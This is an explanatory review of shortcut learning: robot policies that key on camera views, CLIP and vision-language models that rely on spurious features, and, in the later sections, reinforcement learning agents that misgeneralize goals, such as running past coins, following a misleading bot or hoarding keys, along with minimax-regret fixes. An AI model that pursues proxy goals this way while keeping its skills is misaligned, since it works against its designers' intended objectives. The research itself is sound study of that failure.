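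In a simulated scene, Xing and colleagues also tested three policies trained on this collection. They instructed the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset, but all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from another.

### How much correlation pooling creates

Let u be what matters for the task, such as the object and its instruction, and v something irrelevant, such as the camera view. The *entropy* H measures how unpredictable each one is, in bits: 0 if it never varies, 1 for two equally likely values, 2 for four. The *mutual information* I(u, v) is how many bits one reveals about the other. Xing and colleagues measure the correlation by

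normalized mutual information = 2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

which is 0 if u and v are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

They consider two sub-datasets of equal size that share no objects and no views. Within each one, objects and views vary independently. Pooling them has two effects:

- The entropy of u becomes the average of its entropies in the two sub-datasets, plus 1 bit for which sub-dataset an example came from. The same holds for v.
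- The mutual information becomes exactly 1 bit, because the view reveals the sub-dataset and nothing more.

Substituting these values gives

normalized mutual information = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, two for u and two for v.

| Each sub-dataset contains | C | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One object, one view | 0 | 1 |
| Two objects, one view | 2 | 0.67 |
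| Two objects, two views | 4 | 0.5 |
| Ten objects, ten views | 13.3 | 0.23 |

This table assumes equally likely objects and views. In the first row, the view determines the object, so the instruction adds nothing. In the third, the view narrows four objects down to two, and the network needs the instruction to choose between them. The view still provides 1 bit of information about the object in every row, so diversity within the sub-datasets makes the view less able to identify the object on its own but doesn't remove the correlation.

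Sharing an object between the sub-datasets lowers the mutual information more. Suppose each sub-dataset has one view and two objects, with one object in common. The mutual information falls to 0.5 bits and the normalized value to 0.4, compared with 0.67 if all four objects differ.

### Tests with simulated and real robot arms

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In the ten tasks they used, the arm moves a bowl to a red plate, and the instruction names the bowl's starting position. They built two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and starting positions, trained a policy on both, and then tested it with the angles swapped. The scene contained only one bowl, so the image showed where to reach. A policy with the shortcut would instead move the arm to a position it had learned to associate with the camera angle.

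The experiments covered three policies: Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instructions; MiniVLA, a small policy that receives both; and π0, a larger one already trained on extensive robot data. When the ranges of angles were narrow and far apart, all three relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded on the swapped combinations. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together weakened the shortcut and eventually led to some successes. More starting positions per sub-dataset also helped MiniVLA and π0, but not Diffusion Policy. The shortcut usually faded before a policy began to succeed, so a policy with a low shortcut score may still fail the task.

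These simulations show the direction of each effect but not how often it matters in practice, because the researchers chose angles near the point where behavior changed. The formula also doesn't explain why moving the ranges closer helped, since two views that never overlap identify the sub-datasets equally well at any distance. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks learn large visual differences first, which fits the preference for easily extracted features.

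More variety can also make matters worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success on new combinations dropped to zero. The normalized mutual information between viewpoint and task was 0.46 when the ten tasks were split evenly between the two original viewpoints. With ten viewpoints it was 1, because each viewpoint appeared with only one task. Some real sub-datasets have the same flaw. In one from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, and these changes happened to coincide with changes of task.

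The test on a real arm used two cameras and two objects, a tissue bag and a snack bag, both on the table in every demonstration. The researchers recorded 20 demonstrations of the arm moving the tissue bag, all from the left camera, and 20 of it moving the snack bag, all from the right. They fine-tuned π0 on these and then swapped the cameras. As remedies, they tried adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both views, and using an image generator to show each existing scene from the other view.

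| Training data | Shortcut score | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object, filmed from both views | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated images of the other view | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object is an example of sharing between sub-datasets. If it made up half of the data from each view, it lowered the normalized mutual information from 1 to 0.4. The new data still didn't show either bag from the other camera, so a policy could still have used the shortcut by recognizing the third object's instruction and otherwise relying on the view. Apparently, using the instructions for all three objects was easier for π0 to learn.

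The test was small, with 10 trials per condition. If each success rate averages the two swapped combinations, successes rose from 4 in 20 to 15 in 20 when the third object was added. That change is too large to dismiss as chance, but the test covered only one arm, one policy and a few objects. The extra demonstrations also gave the policy more training data, and no control condition added the same number of demonstrations without the third object.

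Human evaluators watched each video and gave it a shortcut score of 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous movement and 0 for an attempt to follow the instruction.

### Why the same data do not mislead every policy

A later replication in LIBERO avoided human scoring. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, counted a shortcut whenever the gripper first closed nearer the wrong bowl position than the right one. They trained several policies on the same two tasks, each with its own viewpoint. With the largest difference between viewpoints, the results were:

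| Policy | Shortcut rate | Success on swapped combinations | Success on training combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 70% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% | 4% | 37% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 62% |

The correlation in the data was the same for every policy, so the dataset alone is not enough to predict whether a policy will take the shortcut. SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 use different pretrained vision-language models, which suggests that this component matters. In all three policies whose layers the researchers examined, the image pushed the early layers toward the shortcut. The instruction corrected this most effectively in the later layers of SmolVLA.

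SmolVLA's shortcut rate of 0% is less impressive given that the policy still failed 90% of the time on the swapped combinations. It also took the shortcut in 27.5% of trials on a real robot when both the color of a cup and the background indicated the task.

Changing the training method can help without new demonstrations. Gerigk and colleagues added a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features, and trained the features to make the classifier fail. The shortcut rate of π0 fell from 99% to 0%, and its success on swapped combinations rose to 48%. However, they chose the strength of this training partly by its success on swapped combinations, results a designer would not normally have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raised the same difficulty about methods for image classifiers.

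*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) trains a policy to predict features of future images that stay the same when the viewpoint, background or lighting changes. In a similar LIBERO test, this policy had a success rate of 0.58, compared with 0 for an ordinary policy, and a shortcut score of 0.05, compared with 0.73. The method also used many artificially altered images that the ordinary policy never received, so some of the improvement may come from more varied data.

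*LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) tested how often standard robot data permit such shortcuts by training policies with the instructions hidden. The table compares these policies' success rates with those of policies that received instructions. RoboCasa is another simulated benchmark, and the other rows are parts of LIBERO.

| Test tasks | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
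| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In every row but the last, a policy can score almost as well just by recognizing the scene, so a high score there is little evidence that it follows instructions. LIBERO Goal is different because the same scene appears with several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove.

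Lian and colleagues conclude that standard policies often ignore language. Their experiment shows that the data allow a policy to do this, but not that policies given instructions actually ignore them. The policy in the middle column learned from all four parts of LIBERO together and scored 97.4% on Goal, so it must have used its instructions there. On two large real-world datasets, the training loss was 0.13 for the policy without instructions and 0.08 for the full policy. They call these losses comparable, but the first is about 60% higher, so the instructions evidently contained useful information that the images did not.

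### Diversity in web-scale image data

Images from the web are far more varied than robot demonstrations, and early evidence suggested that this variety protected against shortcuts. The main example was CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. It learns to match images with their captions and can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "A photo of a flamingo". When researchers tested CLIP and networks trained on ImageNet on altered or unusual images from the ImageNet categories, CLIP lost much less accuracy.

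*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this robustness mainly to the choice of training data. Its experiments ruled out the amount of data, the use of captions and the training objective as the main causes. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports a test of whether the advantage came from web images that resembled the test images. Models retrained without the training images most similar to the test sets kept most of their advantage.

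*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested CLIP models on classes they had never seen in a particular style, such as sketches. Training on more styles helped, with an exception much like the one with ten viewpoints: models that had seen sketches of some other classes did worse than models that had seen no sketches at all. A plausible explanation is that the sketch style had become a cue for the classes that appeared as sketches.

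Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) challenged the idea that CLIP was robust in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They argued that earlier tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models, so they built CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs, to target CLIP's. They took the photographs from the nature website iNaturalist, labeled the backgrounds by hand, and kept the animals for which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each of the 45 animals, photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "hard" group. The model recognized 98% of polar bears on snow but 71% of those on grass.

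Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard photographs. ViT-B/16 is the smallest network in the table and ViT-bigG/14 is the largest. LAION-2B has about five times as many images as LAION-400M, and DataComp-1B is a more carefully filtered collection.

| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 points |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points |
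| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |

More data of the same kind made little difference, while larger networks and better filtering helped considerably. *From What to How* (2025) also reports that larger CLIP models are less affected by spurious features. ImageNet models were more robust than CLIP to the backgrounds in CounterAnimal, but the comparison is unfair to CLIP because the photographs were selected to expose a CLIP model's failures.

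It isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the backgrounds, since the hard photographs might also show animals in unusual poses or at a greater distance. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) hid different regions of each image from a CLIP model to find which ones led to its answer. The model misclassified 32.1% of easy photographs and 46.6% of hard ones, but the background caused only 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones. By this measure, errors due to the background rose from about 2.0% of easy photographs to 3.4% of hard ones, a small part of the 14.5-point difference. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

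This method probably underestimates the role of backgrounds. If CLIP normally uses snow to recognize a polar bear, it may mistake a polar bear on grass for another kind of bear. The method would then attribute that answer to the animal, even though the missing snow caused the mistake. In the same paper, Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes against 20 backgrounds, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points. Flaws in the edited images could explain some of this drop, but its size is still strong evidence that backgrounds matter.

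### SpuriVerse and models that answer questions about images

CounterAnimal tests one suspected cue, the background. Finding others in models trained on web data is still difficult, as *SPELUNKA* (2026) notes. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from mistakes. They studied large vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, and built their benchmark in five steps:

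1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and collected the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these mistakes to a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For example, a model might answer that the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is shining.
3. GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene for each question, one with the misleading feature and one without it. The correct answer was the same in both.
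4. An image generator produced ten images from each description.
5. The researchers kept a question if removing the feature raised accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

The result was 124 correlations, each with the original image and ten synthetic images that contain the misleading feature, for a total of 1,364 questions. In about 37% of the correlations, the most prominent object in the scene distracts from the one the question is about. Another 33% involve objects that usually appear together.

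Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. The "ordinary" questions are a random sample from the same source benchmarks.

| Model | Original images | Synthetic images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33% | 51% | 82% |
| o3 | 29% | 50% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 47% | 83% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37% | 43% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 38% | 43% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 38% | 42% | 78% |
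| Llama 3.2 90B | 31% | 38% | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 37% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 35% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23% | 34% | 77% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 30% | 32% | 73% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 15% | 32% | 73% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21% | 25% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 23% | 74% |
| Random guessing | 41% | 41% | 41% |

On the original images, every model scored below the roughly 41% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's score means little, since the questions came from its own mistakes. But if the questions were merely hard for the other models, they would score near 41%. Scores well below that suggest that many models tend to choose the same wrong answers as GPT-4o.

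The gap between synthetic images and ordinary questions is weaker evidence, because the questions differ. It would be better to compare synthetic images with and without the misleading feature, but the main results omit the ones without it. The final selection step was also noisy. With ten images of each kind, a model that had a 50% chance of being right on every image, with or without the feature, would still show a gap of at least 30 points about 13% of the time. With three such models, at least one would show this gap about a third of the time.

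Yang and colleagues then asked whether a model can learn to resist shortcuts in general. They fine-tuned two models on some of the correlations and tested them on others absent from the fine-tuning data. The table lists accuracy for Llama 3.2 11B first and Qwen2.5-VL 7B second, averaged over five data splits.

| Fine-tuning data | Original images, unseen correlations | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
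| None | 41.6%, 35.2% | 73.4%, 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8%, 34.4% | 71.2%, 79.8% |
| Original images | 59.2%, 45.6% | 66.5%, 81.4% |
| Synthetic images | 80.0%, 78.4% | 56.8%, 67.2% |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 71.2%, 64.8% | 64.7%, 74.5% |

Fine-tuning on synthetic images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen correlations but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 17 and 14 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to attend to the whole scene, and that they did worse on ordinary questions because shortcuts had been helping them there.

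The model may instead have learned a new shortcut. In every synthetic example, the answer suggested by the most prominent feature is wrong, so a model could improve by learning to reject that answer. This rule would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where that answer is usually right. Including ordinary questions in the fine-tuning data should discourage the rule, and accuracy on unseen correlations was still much higher than before. This is evidence that the model learned a more general skill, although accuracy on ordinary questions remained 7 to 9 points below its starting level.

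A warning in the prompt had a smaller effect but reduced accuracy on ordinary questions less. When the researchers told GPT-4o that the image might contain spurious features and asked it to describe them before answering, its accuracy on the original images rose from 16% to 42%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 2 points. The newest models in these experiments, o3 and o4-mini, were released in spring 2025, and there seem to be no published SpuriVerse scores for models released in 2026.

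## Reinforcement learning agents that learn a proxy goal

The robot policies in LIBERO learned by imitating demonstrations, but agents that learn from rewards, through reinforcement learning, can take shortcuts too. If something else in the training environments always coincides with the source of the reward, the agent may learn to seek that instead. It has then learned a *proxy goal*, which earns high reward in training but differs from the designer's intended goal. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to demonstrate this in experiments.

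An agent that misgeneralizes in this way can do worse than one that breaks down. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training, it shared the environment with an expert bot that visited them correctly, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skillfully around obstacles to follow it and lost reward at one sphere after another. It could observe these losses but kept following, even though standing still would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

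To tell the two kinds of failure apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for some goal, or it is a "device" that reacts to its surroundings by a fixed rule:

P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | goal) · prior(goal), summed over possible goals,

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | rule) · prior(rule), summed over possible rules.

An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and the first probability is higher on average. This definition was checked on four kinds of scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The middle columns show negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

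| Scripted behavior | Heading for a goal | Fixed rule | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the usual place, where the goal is | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 99.99% |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, so in their game experiments they inferred the proxy goal from where the agents went. This is less rigorous, because several proxy goals can explain the same path.

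Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment, meaning that a little extra training would be enough for it to succeed. Under this definition, an agent that couldn't recognize a coin away from its usual place would have failed in capability, even if it ran steadily in the wrong direction. Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal internally.

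### A coin that is always in the same place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train agents on some and test them on others. But the coin is at the far right in the test levels too, so an agent's score doesn't show whether it is looking for the coin or just running right. Similarly, held-out photographs can't reveal that an image classifier relies on backgrounds if objects appear against the same backgrounds as in training.

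Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Training on many varied levels had taught them to handle new terrain, but it could not teach them to look for the coin because running right earned the full reward in every training level.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a fixed share of the levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past it, and larger shares reduced this further.

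An agent can also hit the coin by accident if the coin lies in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so they may not have ignored it completely.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a different baseline, a program that randomly alternates between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The program collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the trained agent. With 50,000 test levels, the difference is too large to be chance, but the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain it. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.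 Nearly all of the 59% success rate comes from running right, so the rate is weak evidence that the agent partly understands the task.

The training signal in the 2% experiment was weak. If an agent that ignores the coin still collects it in 59% of random placements, then placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels reduces the agent's total reward by only about 0.8%. This small loss was enough to change how most agents behaved in CoinRun.

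The agents' network had two outputs, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates future reward, which training uses to judge those actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. The critic had apparently learned to value the end wall. To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall, they let the agent pass through it. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies from the same rewards, so correcting the critic alone might not correct the agent's behavior.

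### Cheese, colored objects and keys

A second experiment used mazes in which a mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Enlarging the region improved the results, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, because the corner was still a good guess when the cheese's position varied only slightly.

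Another version of the maze tested whether the agent followed color or shape. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. It was then placed in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. If the designer had meant "find the line", this would be goal misgeneralization. But the training data fit "find the yellow object" equally well, so the test mainly shows which feature was easier for the network to use.

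In the third game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen.

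Unlike reaching the corner or the end of the level, collecting keys was never a perfect substitute for the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn such a proxy because it provides more frequent feedback. They also expect simple proxies to be easier to learn, much as networks favor easily extracted features in images.

Sometimes more variety in ordinary play is enough to keep an agent from learning a proxy goal. In a game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earns reward for collecting apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost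 exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

An agent can also change its own environment until the proxy fails. In another of their games, an agent earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more trees are left. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting faster always earned more reward. Once it became good, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

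### Why rare exceptions may not be enough

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyze when training can rule out a proxy goal. Let V(π, θ) be the average reward that policy π earns in level θ under the intended goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. (They discount later rewards, so a shorter path is slightly better.) They define two kinds of levels:

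- In a *non-distinguishing level*, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example.
- In a *distinguishing level*, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible reward by more than a constant C. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are of this kind.

If no training level distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy, no amount of training can guarantee that the agent learns the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. Training may return an agent with the wrong goal if two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but diverge elsewhere, and if training may return any capable agent that does best in those training situations.

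Adding a few distinguishing levels may not help much either. Suppose they make up 1% of the training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner is optimal on the other 99%, and even if it earns nothing on the 1%, its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training never finds an exactly optimal policy, and if it stops anywhere within 0.01 of the optimum, it could end with the corner policy.

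Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this in their first theorem. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, and suppose training returns some policy within ε of the best average reward. If α is at most ε, one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly everywhere, and its average reward in deployment is more than βC below the best possible. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, not which policy a network would actually learn. In CoinRun, a reduction in reward of under 1% was enough to prevent it.

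### Training for the worst regret

*Regret* is the difference between the reward a policy earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

Instead of maximizing average reward over a fixed set of levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing the largest regret on any level:

minimize over π: max over θ of regret(π, θ).

One can think of this as a game in which an adversary looks for levels where the policy does much worse than it could, and the policy trains on those. A simple example with three mazes, ignoring the length of the path, shows how this differs from other objectives:

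| Maze | Best possible reward | Reward for going to the corner | Regret of going to the corner | Regret of going to the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the cheese is in its usual place in 99% of mazes, a policy that always goes there has an average reward of 0.99, and a policy that looks for the cheese has an average reward of 1. These averages are close enough that the two policies are hard to tell apart. The first policy's largest regret is 1 and the second's is 0, however rare the other mazes are. An adversary that selects mazes with high regret would therefore keep choosing those with the cheese elsewhere until the policy learned to look for it.

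The adversary should not simply minimize reward, because it would then first choose mazes like the one in the third row, where the cheese is walled off and neither policy can earn anything. The policy would learn nothing from these mazes. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this objective, about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents did poorly even on the ordinary mazes.

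Their second theorem is that any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward in deployment, whatever the share of distinguishing levels. The proof is short:

1. The policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has no regret anywhere. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level.
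3. Its average regret in deployment is then at most ε too, and average regret is exactly how far its average reward falls short of the best.

The proxy goal does not appear in this argument, so nobody has to guess it in advance. This is an advantage over GroupDRO, which also trains for the worst case but needs predefined groups. The converse of the theorem also holds, so a policy within ε of the best under every possible mixture of levels must be within ε of the smallest worst-case regret.

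The guarantee depends on several assumptions, though:

- The training method must be able to produce every kind of level that can occur in deployment. This is realistic for a simulated maze but much less so for a robot in people's homes.
- The reward must be correct in distinguishing levels. Designers often don't think about unusual situations when they specify a reward, so this is where it is most likely to be wrong.
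- The adversary must find the level with the highest regret. If it comes within η of the highest, the bound weakens from ε to ε + η.
- The policy must observe everything relevant about the level. Suppose two mazes look identical but have cheese hidden in different places. No policy can be best in both, so some regret is unavoidable, and training has no incentive to push regret in other mazes below that amount.

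Armstrong and colleagues tried to train an agent without using rewards in the new levels. Their program used images from 50 CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins to generate two reward functions that both fit the training data, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A person then chose the intended one. After further training on that choice, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent trained on the average of the two functions, which required no human choice, reached 65.42%. Both are real improvements on 59.13%, but the method belongs to the researchers' company and they tested it on only this game.

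### Tests of adaptive level selection

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on a 13-by-13 grid. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In another, it is usually on a dish, and reaching the dish without the cheese ends the game with no reward. The third is a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%.

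They compared three ways of choosing training levels:

- *Domain randomization* samples levels at random from the fixed mixture.
- *Prioritized level replay* also samples from the mixture, but it stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains only on those.
- *ACCEL* does the same and also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, to obtain similar ones. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes this as exploring the neighborhood of high-regret levels.

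Random sampling failed when distinguishing levels made up less than about 10% of the mixture in the corner game and in keys and chests, or less than about 1% in the dish game. The agents still did well on the usual levels, but on distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried too many keys, so they had kept their skills but learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, so the required share depends on the game.

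The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels than random sampling did, because they selected those levels more often. In the corner game, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL did best when it could calculate the highest possible reward exactly. It was then robust in all three games, even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing.

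None of these methods reliably found distinguishing levels that the mixture did not contain. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed it to move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, it generated distinguishing levels, and the agent avoided the wrong goal even when the mixture contained none. The result therefore depends as much on which levels a method can create as on how it chooses among them.

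The comparison somewhat favors the regret-based methods, which play extra levels to estimate regret and took about twice as long to run. But training longer with random sampling only partly closed the gap. In the dish game, random sampling with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps of play. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million.

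Results in the dish game also depended strongly on how the input was represented. The agent saw the maze as a stack of grids, one marking the cheese and six identical ones marking the dish. With only one dish grid, all the methods became somewhat robust, even with few distinguishing levels. Adding copies of the dish grid made random sampling much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The copies provided no new information, so they closely resemble the amplified features of Hermann and colleagues, which networks used more even though those features were no more predictive.

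### When estimates of regret are wrong

In most games, nobody knows the highest possible reward for a level. The practical version of the method used the highest reward that the agent had ever earned in that level, so that

estimated regret = highest reward so far − average reward now.

This works if the agent occasionally does well by accident. In the corner game, a mouse that usually goes to the corner may sometimes reach the cheese by chance, and the estimate then shows that the mouse could have done better.

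Accidental success is much rarer in keys and chests. Suppose that a good policy could open three chests in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, but the agent spends its time on keys and has never opened more than one. Its true regret is about 2, but its estimated regret is 0. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, the same agent might open three chests on some attempts and two on others, for an estimated regret between 0 and 1. The adversary would then prefer the second level, which can't correct the agent's goal. (These numbers are illustrative.)

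Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in keys and chests. It also did worse than prioritized level replay, probably because it filled its store with variations on levels it had chosen for the wrong reason. With exact regret, it did well in the same game, so the failure was due to the estimate, not the objective.

Wrong estimates can also cause the opposite error, making the adversary concentrate on levels where the agent does badly because of randomness (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes better approximations of regret.

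*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead chooses levels that the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. This does not require knowing the highest possible reward, but it might not help with proxy goals. A mouse that always goes straight to the corner would never solve many of the mazes with cheese elsewhere, so this rule could skip the levels the mouse most needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had tested such methods for goal misgeneralization.

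### How 298 agents chose between objects

The experiments so far trained each agent on one goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when an agent learns one goal and then another, partly because developers also train language models, including tool-using agents, in several stages.

Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Three colors (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) gave 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black goals. This produced 108 agents, including the original 12. They trained another 190 with distracting objects in the mazes, for a total of 298.

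They then tested every agent in mazes with two objects. With one additional color and two additional shapes, there were 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. An agent's "preference" here means only these frequencies.

Nothing in training required the preferences to be consistent. An agent could have favored crosses over rings, rings over pluses and pluses over crosses. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system for rating chess players:

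P(agent reaches A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400)).

For example, if A's score is 200 points above B's and B's is 200 above C's, the agent should choose A over B 76% of the time and A over C 91% of the time. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object each agent would reach more often in the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, but they left out near-ties, which are harder to predict. The agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes were therefore fairly orderly, although a network that simply responded more strongly to some colors and shapes would produce the same result.

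### Earlier goals persist

Training an agent on a new goal adds to what it pursues and does not simply replace the first goal. One agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learned to favor crosses, but it still strongly favored blue objects and diamonds. The same pattern appeared across the agents trained in two stages.

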